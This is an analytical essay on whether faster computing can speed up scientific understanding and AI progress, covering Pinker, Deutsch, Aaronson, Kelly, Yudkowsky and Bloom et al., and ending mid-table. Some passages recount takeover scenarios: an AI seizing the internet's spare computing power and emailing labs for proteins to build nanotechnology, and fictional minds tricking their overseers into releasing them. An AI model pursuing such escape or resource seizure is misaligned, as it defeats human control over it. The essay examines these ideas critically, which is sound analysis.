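# Can computation speed up understanding? Explanation, testing and the speed of AI progress

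## What Pinker claimed and what the words mean

People who forecast the progress of artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about how much computation can speed up the growth of knowledge. Some expect AI systems to take over scientific research, including research on AI itself, and to do it many times faster than human scientists. Others hold that knowledge depends on experiments and observations, which faster computers can't speed up. Steven Pinker, a cognitive psychologist at Harvard University, summarized this second view as "understanding does not obey Moore's Law".

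Moore's law is the observation, which the engineer Gordon Moore made in 1965 and revised in 1975, that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. At that rate, the number grows from one million to 32 million in a decade. This is a trend rather than a law of nature, and the industry has kept it going with a growing research effort. Pinker uses the phrase loosely, as most people do, to mean that computing keeps getting faster and cheaper.

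### Pinker's argument

The fullest version comes from Pinker's essay *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, in John Brockman's collection *Possible Minds* (2019). The essay argues against the idea of a sudden AI takeover, in which an AI thinks millions of times faster than people, uses its intelligence to make itself more intelligent, and is beyond anyone's control from the moment it starts running. Pinker thinks this idea treats intelligence as a potion that animals have a little of, humans have more of, and a future machine will have even more of. In his view, intelligence is a collection of mechanisms, each built on knowledge of how to reach a particular goal in a particular domain. Recognizing a face takes different knowledge from simulating the climate, so adding more of a single ingredient does not make a machine better at everything.

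In 1814 the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intellect that knew the laws of physics and the position and motion of every particle in the universe. This intellect, now called Laplace's demon, could calculate the whole future. Faster computing would give the demon knowledge faster, because it already has the data and the laws and only has to calculate. Pinker says that nobody will ever build such a demon, for "many reasons" that he does not list. A real system starts without most of the data, and often without the laws. It has to learn about objects and people "one domain at a time", in a cycle that runs at "the pace at which events unfold in the physical world". In the sentence about Moore's law, Pinker writes that knowledge comes from "formulating explanations and testing them against reality", and that running an algorithm faster is no substitute. He adds that reading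 the whole internet would not make a machine omniscient, because even Big Data is finite and there is no limit to what can be known.

The remark about finite data matters little, because it rules out only omniscience. An AI could fall far short of that and still learn much faster than people, who have also only ever had finite data. Pinker is also arguing only against a takeover that happens at once. An AI that did thirty years of research in three would be consistent with his conclusion, but a forecaster would care a great deal about that tenfold speedup.

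Pinker had published nearly the same passage a year earlier, in *Existential Threats*, a chapter of his book *Enlightenment Now* (2018), and in a magazine adaptation of it, Popular Science's *We're told to fear robots*. Both versions include the demon, the separate domains, the finite data and the sentence about Moore's law, but not the clause about the pace of physical events. The closest passage from 2018 is a quotation from the computer scientist Ramez Naam, who imagines an AI that designs a better microprocessor in an instant and then has to wait for someone to build and supply the factories. Naam's delay is mostly in making things, and Pinker did not add a delay in learning things until 2019, when he offered it as one of the reasons why understanding does not obey Moore's law.

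The Effective Altruism Forum post *enlightened concerns of tomorrow*, an early response to the book, quotes the Moore's law sentence as a sign that Pinker misunderstands AI safety research. It then objects to Pinker's advice to deal with a malevolent "Doomsday Computer" by not building one, since developers might build a dangerous system without meaning to. This is a fair reply to the advice, but it does not address the sentence about knowledge.

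### Explanation, prediction and capability

Tides can illustrate the main terms. A harbour's tide table is a prediction of when high water will come. An explanation is an account of why something happens, in this case that the gravity of the moon and the sun pulls unevenly on the oceans. A clerk can draw up a decent tide table by extending the pattern in old records, without knowing that gravity is involved. Understanding means having an explanation and being able to use it on new cases. For example, someone who understands tides can work out that an Earth without a moon would still have tides, but smaller ones.

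In AI, a capability is something a system can do, such as beating every human at chess, whether or not anyone can explain how it does it. Compute is the amount of calculation available for training or running AI systems, so the same chips supply twice as much compute in two months as in one.

Pinker switches between these terms without saying so. He says that "understanding" does not obey Moore's law, but that "knowledge" comes from explanations and tests. Earlier in the essay he defines knowledge very broadly, as patterns in matter or energy that are systematically related to states of the world, to mathematical and logical truths, and to one another. By that definition the tide table is knowledge, and so is whatever a trained neural network has stored in its connections, even if it contains no explanation. If Pinker means knowledge in this broad sense, then whether it always comes from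 explanations is a factual question, and he could be wrong. If he means only understanding, he is right almost by definition, but we can't conclude anything from that about what AI systems will be able to do.

AI itself fits the broad reading poorly. Pinker wrote in both 2018 and 2019 that its recent successes owed more to faster chips and bigger data than to a better understanding of intelligence. At the time he thought the resulting systems were brittle and could do little with problems outside their training. In September 2025 he told the economist Tyler Cowen that language models could do more than he would have guessed from how they are built (*Steven Pinker on Coordination, Common Knowledge, and the Retreat of Liberal Enlightenment*, Conversations with Tyler, 2025). He added that no one will know what makes them intelligent until researchers probe the "black box". Pinker still suspects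 that the models work quite differently from a brain, because their training amounts to some 30,000 years of listening, while a child can speak after two. But by his own account, engineers achieved the capability without yet having an explanation for it.

### Three claims in one sentence

Pinker's view combines three claims, and one can be true even if another is false. The explanation claim is that knowledge grows by formulating explanations. The testing claim is that explanations have to pass tests against reality. A test is any check that can prove an idea wrong: an experiment, an observation, a program run or a proof check. The pace claim is that tests run at the speed of events in the world, so faster computing cannot speed up the growth of knowledge in proportion.

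The explanation claim and the pace claim can each hold without the other. A plant breeder who keeps seed from the best plants every year can improve a crop without any theory of heredity, but still has to wait for each harvest, so the explanation claim fails and the pace claim holds. A programmer looking for a bug usually does need an idea of why the program crashes, but can test that idea in seconds, or sooner on a faster machine, so the explanation claim usually holds and the pace claim fails. A philosopher who believed that reason alone could discover the laws of nature would accept the explanation claim and reject the testing claim. The pace claim, however, depends on the testing claim, because slow tests can delay progress only if progress needs tests.

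The words "in proportion" can be made exact. Suppose a research project takes C years of thinking and W years of waiting for tests. If computers make the thinking s times faster and leave the waiting alone, the project takes C/s + W years, and the speed-up is

(C + W) / (C/s + W).

However large s becomes, this stays below 1 + C/W. With six years of thinking and four of waiting, thinking a thousand times faster cuts the project from ten years to just over four, a speed-up of about 2.5. Computer engineers use the same arithmetic, known as Amdahl's law, to work out the most a program can gain from speeding up one part of it. The larger the share of the project spent waiting, the lower the limit.

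A steady supply of reliable new knowledge, in Pinker's broad sense, would count against the explanation claim if neither people nor machines could explain why it holds. AI's prediction of protein structures is one candidate, though philosophers disagree about what kind of progress it represents. Pinker himself supplied another in a public conversation with the physicist David Deutsch in late 2023, which Walker published as *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*. Citing the psychologist Philip Tetlock's research on political forecasting, Pinker said that people with big ideas and identifiable ideologies forecast much worse than "nerds" who collect every scrap of data and make their best guess without any deep explanation. Deutsch answered that he would still bet on explanatory knowledge over extrapolated trends, though he allowed that extrapolating a trend is sometimes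 explanatory knowledge too. He also suspected a selection effect, because people with really good explanations do not spend their time writing newspaper columns. That may well be true of columnists, but it does not explain how the "nerds" forecast well.

The testing claim is the hardest of the three to disprove. A counterexample would be a method that kept producing reliable results without anyone ever checking them, but we could only find out that they were reliable by checking them.

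There are two objections to the pace claim. First, in some fields a test is itself a computation, so a faster computer shortens W as well as C. Mathematics is the clearest case, and since Pinker counts relations to mathematical truths as knowledge, the pace claim cannot hold for all knowledge as he defines it. Second, in other fields, better thinking might reduce the number of tests a project needs, even if each test takes as long as before. The formula treats W as fixed, but Pinker and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson argued in 2022 about, among other things, how far thought can shorten it.

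### Popper and Deutsch

The idea that knowledge grows by explanation and testing comes from the philosopher Karl Popper, who set it out in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1934) and *Conjectures and Refutations* (1963). Popper started from a problem with induction, the step from observed cases to a general rule. No number of white swans can prove that all swans are white, though a single black swan disproves it. Popper concluded that scientists guess at theories rather than derive them from data, and then look for observations that would show the guesses to be wrong. A theory that survives is still a guess, though a better one than the theories that failed, and its later failures become the next problems to solve. Popper counted a theory as scientific only if some possible observation could contradict it.

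Deutsch builds on this, and Pinker's endnote to the Moore's law sentence in *Enlightenment Now* lists Deutsch's 2011 book *The Beginning of Infinity* among its sources. That book's first chapter, *The Reach of Explanations* (Deutsch, 2011), opens with the night sky. The unaided eye sees a few thousand glowing dots, which are spheres of hot gas millions of kilometres across and light years away. Someone had to think of that explanation, because nobody could have reached it just by observing more dots.

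Deutsch also thinks that being testable is not enough to make a theory good. For him, a good explanation is hard to vary, meaning that you cannot change its details without spoiling its account of what it is supposed to explain. One of his examples is the Greek myth in which winter comes because the goddess Demeter grieves while her daughter Persephone is away in the underworld. The myth is testable because it implies that winter comes everywhere at once, and it is false because Australia has summer during the Greek winter. But a believer could switch to another god or another motive and still have an explanation of winter. The modern explanation is that the Earth's axis is tilted, so each hemisphere leans towards the sun for half the year. Almost none of its details can be changed without spoiling it, and it implies that the two hemispheres have opposite seasons without any further assumption.

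Pinker's short sentence leaves out a point Deutsch made in an earlier book, *The Fabric of Reality* (1997), that scientists reject most theories without doing any experiment. Nobody would run a trial to test whether eating a kilogram of grass cures the common cold, because the theory doesn't explain how the grass would work. Rejecting bad explanations takes only thought, and a faster thinker could do more of it. So someone can accept Deutsch's whole account of knowledge and still expect fast computers to help a good deal before the first experiment begins.

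### Where Deutsch and Pinker disagree

In the 2023 conversation, Pinker restates the pace claim with a medical example: people learn whether a treatment works from randomized controlled trials, so knowledge grows "at a rate that will be limited by the world". Deutsch agrees, and calls runaway improvement one of the least plausible parts of the doom scenario. He argues that an AI could improve its own hardware only by doing science, and experiments take time "no matter how fast it thinks". This is a good argument about hardware, but it applies much less to an AI that improves its own software, where the experiment may consist of running a program.

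Deutsch and Pinker disagree about artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI with the full range of human mental abilities. Deutsch argues that it must be possible. A universal computer can perform any computation that any physical object can perform, and a brain is a physical object, so some program would make a computer think as a person does. He says we lack only the knowledge of how to write it. Pinker accepts that such a program exists in theory but doubts that the idea is useful. He says specialized tools work better and nobody should expect ChatGPT to learn to drive. Deutsch replies that washing machine manufacturers used to build a special circuit for each machine but switched to general-purpose chips when those became cheaper. Pinker answers that you would not want to play video games on the washing machine's chip.

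Deutsch's stronger argument is about uranium. In 1900 nobody looking for a way to generate plenty of electricity a century later would have studied the uranium atom, and a machine that could not think about uranium would never have invented nuclear power. Nobody can know in advance which domain will hold the answer to a problem, so a machine confined to the domains that look relevant will eventually get stuck. Pinker concedes that a machine may need unlimited knowledge, but he does not see why it should need unlimited goals, and he would rather build AI systems as tools. Deutsch thinks a creative system must also be able to revise its values, and that AGIs would therefore be people with rights, though he saw no sign of one in 2023. If he is right that AGIs are possible, machines will one day formulate explanations as well as people do. The explanation claim will then give no reason to expect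 them to be slow, and anything that still held them back would have to come from testing.

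## Einstein run a thousand times faster

*Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!*, which Aaronson published in June 2022, contains an essay by Pinker, Aaronson's response and Pinker's reply. Pinker called general intelligence a meaningless concept. Aaronson admitted that he could not define superintelligence, but offered as an example a program that says whatever Albert Einstein would say in a given situation, a thousand times faster. Given the physics that Einstein knew in 1904, the program would find special relativity in a few hours and general relativity a few days later. The arithmetic is about right, since Einstein took ten years to get from special to general relativity, and a thousandth of ten years is just under four days. In a year, the program would do as much thinking as Einstein could have done in a thousand years at his peak.

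One way to build it would be to simulate Einstein's brain neuron by neuron. Nobody can do that, but Aaronson only needed it to be possible in principle, which follows from Deutsch's argument about universal computers. A faster computer would run the simulation faster. Aaronson added sped-up versions of the mathematicians John von Neumann and Srinivasa Ramanujan and the novelist Jane Austen, all able to work together, and asked whether they would soon be the leading intellectual force on Earth. He thought they would still need experiments. The simulated Einstein could propose them to human physicists, but would wait "an excruciatingly long subjective time" for the results.

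Pinker replied that in many areas "Einstein was no Einstein". In the early 1950s, for example, Einstein thought that only a world government could save humanity from destroying itself, and Pinker did not think that producing such advice in seconds would be superintelligent. That is a reasonable objection to the word "superintelligent", but a machine that discovered relativity in a week would matter a great deal even if its politics were naive. Pinker's other two answers are about speed.

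### Searching for theories

Pinker argued that the number of possible theories grows exponentially with their complexity, so searching them a thousand times faster would make no more difference than "a rounding error". To see why, write each theory as a string of n bits, or zeros and ones. There are 2ⁿ such strings, so every extra bit doubles the number. Suppose a blind search, which tries strings with no idea where to look, can get through N of them in the time available. It can then cover every theory of up to about log₂N bits. A search a thousand times faster covers

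log₂(1000N) = log₂N + log₂1000 ≈ log₂N + 10 bits.

If the old search could cover all theories 100 bits long, the new one can cover all theories 110 bits long. Finding a 200-bit theory this way would still be hopeless. At a billion billion tries per second, trying every candidate would take about 5 × 10³⁴ years, and the thousandfold speed-up would only cut this to 5 × 10³¹ years.

John Lawrence Aspden, a reader of the blog, objected that the speed-up is not a rounding error, because the search would finish a thousand times sooner. He is right, but Pinker is also right that the speed-up often wouldn't help. It makes a thousand-year search practical, but usually not one that would have taken longer than the age of the universe.

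Aaronson replied that Pinker had pulled a "switcheroo". The thought experiment starts with a program as good as Einstein at finding shortcuts through the space of theories, and only then speeds it up. Einstein's method, which was not to try strings of symbols, took ten years to produce general relativity. Run a thousand times faster, it would take less than four days. Pinker had written that progress depends on searching the tiny part of the space where true theories are likely to be, and that this takes quality of intelligence as well as speed, but Aaronson had already assumed that quality.

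Aaronson returned to the point in July, when a reader brought up the "no free lunch" theorem, that no search method beats any other on average over all possible problems. He answered that nobody cares about that average. The real world has much structure that a method can exploit, and without it human brains would not work either. The search for mathematical proofs is exponential too, yet AI systems found some very hard proofs in 2026.

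The exponential argument therefore fails for Einstein's known discoveries, but it works better for the ones that would come next, because they might get harder quickly. Suppose the first takes a year of thought and each later one takes twice as long as the one before. The first nine would take 511 years and the tenth another 512, so a thousand years of thought would produce nine discoveries rather than a thousand. Aaronson allowed that Einstein might not have achieved much more with a thousand years and all of modern knowledge, but called this a "radical, non-obvious position". It seems less radical given that Einstein lived for almost forty years after general relativity and spent much of that time on a unified theory of gravity and electromagnetism, without success.

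### Speed and talent

The computer scientist Ernest Davis, who had taken part in the emails that led to the debate, instead imagined speeding up a mediocre scientist of 1910 who rejected relativity, atoms and Darwinian evolution. Run a thousand times faster, this man would write thousands of mediocre papers. Davis concluded that genius has little to do with speed, and that nobody could say how much more a faster Einstein would have discovered after general relativity. He also argued that a sped-up Jane Austen might have written *Pride and Prejudice* in minutes, but her next novel would not necessarily have been *Emma*, because a great novel draws on a lifetime of experience.

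Aaronson had assumed talent as well as speed, so Davis's mediocre scientist does not refute him. The example of Austen is a better objection, because it suggests that talent needs new experience, which computers do not speed up. Aaronson replied that he could simulate a whole community of great thinkers, who would learn from one another. That would help more in mathematics, where the members could check each other's work, than in a science that was short of data. Aaronson came to think that the debate was almost entirely about the power of "pure intellectual ability to shape the world", and wondered whether thinking machines in data centres would "churn uselessly" for lack of material from outside.

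The second round of the debate, in Aaronson's *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!*, moved away from speed. The writer Sarah Constantin had pointed out that Pinker defends g, a statistical measure of how far people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. If g measures something real, a machine could perhaps have far more of it than any human. Pinker answered that g describes differences between people and does not explain how thinking works. In his analogy, cars with better engines may also tend to have better sound systems, but nobody can design a supercar by extrapolating from a consumer magazine's overall ratings. He compared superintelligence to Superman's powers, which anyone could recognize but no real physiology produces.

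Aaronson took this as a concession that superintelligence is a coherent idea, and that the only question is whether it is physically possible. He saw no reason to think that the human brain is near the limit of what is possible. The width of the birth canal and the body's energy supply restricted its size, and evolution did not select it for algebraic number theory. Pinker replied that technologies can be possible and still never arrive, like the nuclear-powered vacuum cleaners that people expected in the 1960s. He also preferred specialized tools, as he later told Deutsch, since even driving was proving hard to automate. Aaronson imagined a nineteenth-century sceptic making the same argument against a single device that plays music, keeps a calendar and simulates physics. The sceptic would have been wrong to conclude that no such device would ever exist, even though each task was hard.

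Aaronson had the better argument about what is possible. Pinker is right that a high score doesn't tell us how to design a machine, but simulating a brain would not require such a design. This does not affect Pinker's second answer, about speed, which would apply to any machine, however intelligent.

### Waiting for results

In his second answer, Pinker repeated the pace claim. He said particle accelerators, space probes, wet labs (where scientists work with chemicals and living material) and clinical trials would still produce data "at a rate set by the world". This would also slow the search for theories, since scientists use existing results to decide where to look next.

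If a share f of research time goes into thinking and the rest into waiting, the formula from the previous section gives, for thinking a thousand times faster, a speed-up of

1 / ((1 − f) + f/1000).

| Share of time spent thinking | Speed-up when thinking is 1,000 times faster | Limit for infinitely fast thinking |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 2 |
| 90% | 10 | 10 |
| 99% | 91 | 100 |
| 99.9% | 500 | 1,000 |

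Pinker wrote that speeding up scientists a thousandfold "would not speed up science a thousandfold", and the table supports this. But science could still speed up enormously. With a speed-up of 91, a century of research would take thirteen months, and even with a speed-up of ten it would take only a decade.

General relativity shows how much the waiting can vary. Einstein could check one prediction immediately against old records, because astronomers had known since 1859 that Mercury's orbit turns slightly faster than Newton's theory predicts. Another prediction, that the sun's gravity bends starlight by a certain angle, needed a total solar eclipse, and astronomers did not confirm it until 1919. If Aaronson's program had started at the end of 1904, it could have had the theory in January 1905. The next good chance to test the starlight prediction would have been the eclipse that crossed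 Spain in August. Even if astronomers had been ready for it, the program would have waited more than six hundred years by its own clock. The whole job would have taken eight months instead of over fourteen years, about a twentyfold speed-up.

Another commenter, Mateus Araújo, argued that a superintelligence could have started much earlier. Physicists had the mechanics and electromagnetism behind special relativity by 1862, and mathematicians could develop the geometry for general relativity without experiments. On that view, the two theories came 43 and 53 years later than they had to, because the thinking took that long. The argument relies partly on hindsight, since we know which ideas of 1862 were worth pursuing. A thinker at the time would also have had to work through the ones that led nowhere.

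The most important thing missing from the formula is that a better thinker may need fewer tests. Suppose a thousand theories are equally likely and each test gives a yes or a no. A scientist who always picks a test that rules out half of the remaining theories will need about ten tests. One whose tests each rule out only a tenth of them will need about 66. If better thinking cuts the waiting by a factor k, the speed-up becomes

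1 / ((1 − f)/k + f/1000).

With half the time spent waiting and k equal to 10, the speed-up is about 20 instead of 2, so choosing tests well can matter more than thinking faster. Good choices also change what the exponential argument implies, because even though there may be 2ⁿ possible theories, n well-chosen yes-or-no tests can be enough to single out one, provided someone can work out which tests to run.

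The formula can also overestimate the gain from faster thinking. Scientists think while they wait, and if a year of analysis runs alongside a year-long experiment, faster analysis saves no time. But a laboratory with enough money can run many tests at once, and fast thinkers can move to problems that need little testing. The models economists use to forecast AI progress allow for some of this by letting one research input partly replace another.

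### Kelly's "thinkism"

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of Wired magazine, made Pinker's point about waiting in *Thinkism*, a 2008 post on his blog, The Technium, ten years before *Enlightenment Now* was published. Kelly argued against the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems. He was responding to a scenario in which an AI takes over the internet's spare computing power, works out how to design artificial proteins within hours, and orders some from laboratories by email. Two days later it has the parts for a device that builds advanced nanotechnology. Kelly answered that "not much" would happen on the day after a smarter-than-human AI appears. Nobody can learn how cells age just by reading every published paper and thinking hard. It also takes experiments, and most experiments on living things take days, months or years because a cell's metabolism cannot be hurried.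 Simulations can run faster, but someone still has to check them against real cells.

This is a good argument against revolutions that take a day or two. Kelly expected AI to make discovery much faster, so he was not arguing against large speed-ups over several years. But he went too far when he wrote that physicists a thousand times smarter would "know nothing new" without a particle collider, since Einstein explained Mercury's orbit with data published more than fifty years earlier.

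In a later version, The Technium's *The Thinkism Fallacy*, Kelly added that IQ is overrated in science and that imagination and persistence often matter more. If the aim is to show what machines will lack, data and experience are better examples than persistence, since a program can repeat an analysis all night.

*Think Twice* (2013), a reply to Kelly, gives examples of discoveries that seem to have been delayed by the lack of an idea rather than a lack of equipment. The Egyptians, Greeks and Romans had the materials for a hot-air balloon, but the first recorded flight was in 1783. It then lists four ways to speed up experiments: run each one faster, get more out of each one, run many at once, and choose better ones. One machine that already existed could test 1,536 chemical compounds at a time, using 23 billionths of a litre of each. A physicist could drop a cell-sized grain of diamond inside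 a tiny vacuum chamber instead of dropping weights from the Leaning Tower of Pisa. A more intelligent researcher might learn from ten experiments what a less intelligent one would need a thousand to learn.

These methods work much better for some experiments than for others. The physicist saves time by working on a smaller scale, because a fall from the tower takes more than three seconds and a fall of one millimetre takes about a seventieth of a second. But someone who wants to know whether a drug keeps people healthy for ten years has to wait ten years. Treating ten thousand patients at once gives a more precise answer, but not an earlier one. The researcher could look for an early sign in the blood that predicts the later outcome, but would need long studies to show that the sign can be trusted. *Think Twice* suggests that ten experiments might replace a thousand, but does not show that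 this would work in biology.

### Three frames of a falling apple

If better thinkers need less data, the best might need very little. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, took this idea to an extreme in his 2008 short story *That Alien Message*. It is set on an Earth where the average IQ is 140 and people with Einstein's ability are common. One night the stars begin to flicker, sending one bit of information per second. The message stops after six weeks and turns out to be a single image of about four million bits. Scientists have ten years to study it before the next one arrives. From the first few images they work out that the objects shown are in a five-dimensional space, and they find most of its physics. Much later they discover that they live in a simulation run by slow and rather stupid aliens, whom they trick into giving them access to the outside world.

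Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein came nowhere near using his data efficiently. He writes that a superintelligence with a webcam would think of general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame of a video of a falling apple, though perhaps not as the leading one. Limited data limits what anyone can learn, since one bit can on average rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities, but human science is far below that limit. The standard for comparison is Solomonoff induction, an ideal method that considers every hypothesis a computer could run, gives simpler ones more weight, and updates all the weights with each new observation.

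That method would need infinite computing power. Yudkowsky's limit measures how much information the data contain, not how much work it takes to extract it. Pinker's exponential argument does apply here, because going through every hypothesis is a blind search, and a thousandfold speed-up adds only ten bits. To get near the limit, a machine would also need good shortcuts.

Even in the story, thinking does not replace testing. After ten years of work on the first image, a planet full of geniuses is left with two leading theories, one about a five-dimensional space and one about a cellular automaton, a grid whose cells change by fixed rules. They can choose between the two after two minutes of new data, because the first 128 bits of the second image fit the five-dimensional theory and look nothing like what the leading automaton theories predicted.

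titotal, a computational physicist who writes under that name, examined the apple claim in 2023 and found that the webcam would not show enough. A machine could learn a lot from the first few frames. It might work out that there are solid objects, that they move in three dimensions, and that the apple is accelerating. But each new frame soon adds very little. The machine also has no way to tell that gravity is a pull between masses. Two apples of 100 grams each, half a metre apart, attract each other so weakly that after ten seconds each would have moved about a billionth of a metre. (titotal's own figure is about ten times smaller, because of a slip that makes no difference to the argument.) A gentle breeze pushes on an apple billions of times harder. What the camera would show is two apples falling side by side and not moving towards each other, which looks like evidence against Newton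 to anyone who doesn't know that there is a planet underneath.

Henry Cavendish measured the gravitational pull between objects in a laboratory in the 1790s, but he needed a heavy lead ball, a very sensitive balance and an enclosure to keep out the wind. titotal argues that nobody makes such a measurement by accident, because someone has to isolate the effect and build equipment on the right scale. titotal also asks readers to study pictures of an apple and some grass, and later reveals that both are computer graphics, made by software that contains neither Newton's theory nor Einstein's.

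titotal reads the claim more strongly than Yudkowsky wrote it, as saying that the machine would have good reason to believe general relativity. Yudkowsky wrote only that the theory would be under consideration, and one of titotal's own examples makes this easier to accept. The apple might be falling, titotal says, because the camera is on an accelerating spaceship. Einstein started from much the same idea, that someone in a closed lift cannot tell gravity from acceleration. So a machine might well think of the idea behind general relativity. It would still have no reason to prefer that theory to simpler ones that fit the video equally well. titotal agrees that an AI could have found the laws of physics much faster than people did, given the same experiments.

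### Testing a machine on old physics

Researchers have begun to try a version of Aaronson's thought experiment without the simulated brain. In February 2026 Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, suggested training a language model only on what people knew in 1911 to see whether it could find general relativity. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* ("Can AI achieve an Einstein-style scientific breakthrough?"), a newspaper article by 张 (2026), describes two early attempts. Michael Hla, an independent researcher, trained a model on text from before 1900 and gave it observations such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. One of its outputs described light as breaking up into many independent pulses, which is close to Einstein's idea of light quanta, but the model mostly failed and imitated the style of old physics texts. Nick Levine and colleagues used a 1930 cutoff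 for their training text, but their model could sometimes answer questions about the 1950s, which suggests that later text had leaked in.

These results are weak evidence of what stronger systems could do. According to *Can an LLM Trained Only on Pre-1900 Text Rediscover Modern Physics?*, Hla's model had 3.3 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and was trained on about 22 billion tokens, or pieces of words. The largest models are hundreds of times bigger. But there may not be enough old text to train a model of that size, and a larger collection would be harder to keep free of later knowledge.

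In *LLMs can't jump*, Zahavy (2026), a researcher at Google DeepMind, argues that a language model of any size could work out the consequences of Einstein's assumptions but could not come up with the assumptions. Einstein had too little data to find them by generalizing, and nobody can deduce a starting assumption. He had to make what he called a jump, and Zahavy thinks a machine would need a model of the physical world to do the same. This is an argument about how language models work, not an experiment, and a model that passed Hassabis's test would refute it. If Zahavy is right, running today's models a thousand times faster would not produce general relativity. But his account of the history counts against Pinker's second answer, because it makes general relativity a case where the hard part was the thinking and there was little data to wait for.

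*Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) proposes giving AI systems artificial worlds with hidden laws, which offers a way to separate the two obstacles. Tests in such a world can be computations, so a machine that fails even with plenty of tests probably lacks the ability to invent theories. If machines learned to find the laws of artificial worlds, or rediscovered relativity from old data, but made no comparable advance in real physics, the remaining theories might be too complex to find or impossible to test with any experiment we can do. If they were impossible to test, a faster Einstein could think of the right theory but couldn't find out that it was right.

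## Moore's law and the growing effort behind it

Under Moore's law, the number of transistors on a chip grew exponentially for about half a century because engineers kept learning how to make transistors smaller. Like other scientists, they had to form explanations and test them. This progress depended on new knowledge, yet Pinker contrasts Moore's law with understanding as if the growth happened by itself. Economists have measured how much research this growth required.

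### How engineers kept the trend going

In 1965 Moore was head of research at Fairchild Semiconductor, an early chip company. He noticed that the number of components on the most economical chip had roughly doubled every year, and predicted that it would reach 65,000 by 1975. He later revised the doubling time to two years. Like the clerk with the tide table, he was mostly extending a pattern. Unlike the tides, though, this pattern could continue only if people kept working out how to improve chips.

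Some of that work needed theory. In 1974 Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM calculated that if engineers shrank a transistor and lowered its voltage by the same factor, a given area of chip would use no more power than before. So the industry could pack transistors more tightly without overheating the chips, and this worked until the mid-2000s. By then one insulating layer in each transistor was only about five atoms thick, and electrons were leaking through it by quantum tunnelling, in which a particle crosses a barrier it lacks the energy to climb over. Tunnelling falls off steeply as a barrier gets thicker, so engineers knew they needed a thicker layer of some other material with the same electrical effect. They could not work out from theory which material would also survive manufacturing, so they had to try many. In 2007 Intel, which Moore had co-founded, began selling chips with a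 hafnium-based insulator.

Such tests are slow and expensive. A silicon wafer goes through hundreds of steps and typically spends two or three months in a factory that costs billions of dollars. Chip-makers can run many tests at once, but if each round depends on the results of the last, they can fit only about ten rounds into two years. Simulations replace some of these tests.

Engineers also had the best computers of their day to help them. They drew the layout of Intel's first microprocessor, which had 2,300 transistors, by hand in about 1970, but nobody could lay out a modern chip with billions of transistors that way. The doubling time stayed at about two years even as the designers' computers became enormously faster. This is good evidence for the pace claim, with two qualifications. First, the industry planned around a two-year cycle so that new equipment and new designs would be ready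 together, and it may not have tried to go faster. Second, the engineers still had to come up with the ideas themselves, because the computers only did calculations.

### Eighteen times as many researchers

In a 1990 model by the economist Paul Romer, a fixed number of researchers could keep an economy growing at a constant rate forever, and twice as many would double the rate. US research spending then rose a great deal, while growth stayed at about two percent a year. Defenders of models like Romer's answered that researchers had spread out over more products, so the effort behind each one might not have changed. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, checked this by looking at individual products, including computer chips.

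To measure research effort, they added up what the main chip companies spent on research and development (R&D) and divided it by the wage of a highly educated worker. A company that spends $100 million when such a worker earns $100,000 counts as having a thousand "effective researchers", even though some of the money pays for equipment and materials. The economists then used a simple identity:

growth rate = research productivity × number of effective researchers.

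Research productivity here means the growth rate divided by the number of researchers, so it is calculated rather than observed directly.

The number of transistors on a chip grew by about 35% a year, which with continuous compounding doubles it every two years. Between 1971 and 2014 that rate hardly changed, but the number of effective researchers rose about 18-fold. If we count the 1971 researchers as one unit, the identity gives

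1971: 35% = 35% × 1

2014: 35% ≈ 1.9% × 18.

So by 2014, a research effort once large enough to double the transistor count in two years would have needed about 36 years to do so. Research productivity fell by about 6.5% a year, halving roughly every ten years, so each doubling of the transistor count took about 14% more researchers than the one before.

Bloom and colleagues found the same pattern in farming and medicine. Crop yields rose steadily while research to improve them grew much faster. For several cancers and heart disease, they compared the years of life saved by falling death rates with the amount of medical research, and found that research productivity fell by factors of 1.2 to 25. They also estimated that the United States must double its research effort every 13 years to keep its economy growing at the same rate. According to Nintil, a blog about science and economics, a 2020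 follow-up found falling research productivity outside the United States too.

### What more effort buys

Progress can continue while research productivity falls, as long as research effort grows fast enough. Bloom and colleagues model research productivity as proportional to A^(−β). Here A is the level of technology, measured for chips by the number of transistors, and β is how quickly research gets harder as A rises. To keep A growing at a steady rate g, effort has to grow at the rate βg. For chips, effort grew at about 6.7% a year and transistor counts at 35%, so β is about 0.19.

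The same model shows what would have happened if chip-makers had never hired anyone beyond their 1971 numbers. After t years, the transistor count would have grown by a factor of

(1 + βgt)^(1/β).

With g at 35% and t at 43 years, this comes to about 1,200, whereas the actual count grew more than a millionfold. The doubling time would have risen from two years to almost eight and kept rising.

So in this field knowledge grew exponentially because effort did too. People cannot keep that up indefinitely. A workforce that grows by 7% a year doubles about every ten years. That is far faster than the world's population grows, so the industry has to keep drawing people and money away from other work.

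AI might supply the effort instead. *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, from the Washington think tank Economic Innovation Group, accepts that if Bloom and colleagues are right, the economy needs a large number of AI systems doing research. But the 18-fold increase in effort includes spending on equipment and test wafers as well as on people. AI could do the engineers' thinking without providing the equipment or wafers, and economists who model AI research disagree about how far more thinking can make up for a shortage of physical resources.

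### Are ideas really harder to find?

A transistor count measures capability rather than understanding. One doubling might need a single deep insight and the next fifty small adjustments, but both count equally in the identity. Bloom and colleagues define an idea as whatever makes the technology grow by a fixed percentage, and they admit that "Is Exponential Growth Getting Harder to Achieve?" would have been a more accurate title in some ways. Their result therefore shows how hard it is to keep up a rate of progress, but not whether insights have become rarer.

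The choice of unit also matters a great deal. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a short comment that uses a figure of 25 times as many researchers, points out that chips had become about 32 million times denser since the early 1970s. The next doubling would add another 32 million times the original density, so it seems odd to be surprised that it takes more people than the first. Guzey, Rischel and colleagues, in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"* (2021), worked out what happens to the results under other definitions of an idea:

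| Field | What each idea adds | Change in research productivity |
|---|---|---|
| Chips, 1971–2014 | A fixed percentage more transistors | Down 18-fold |
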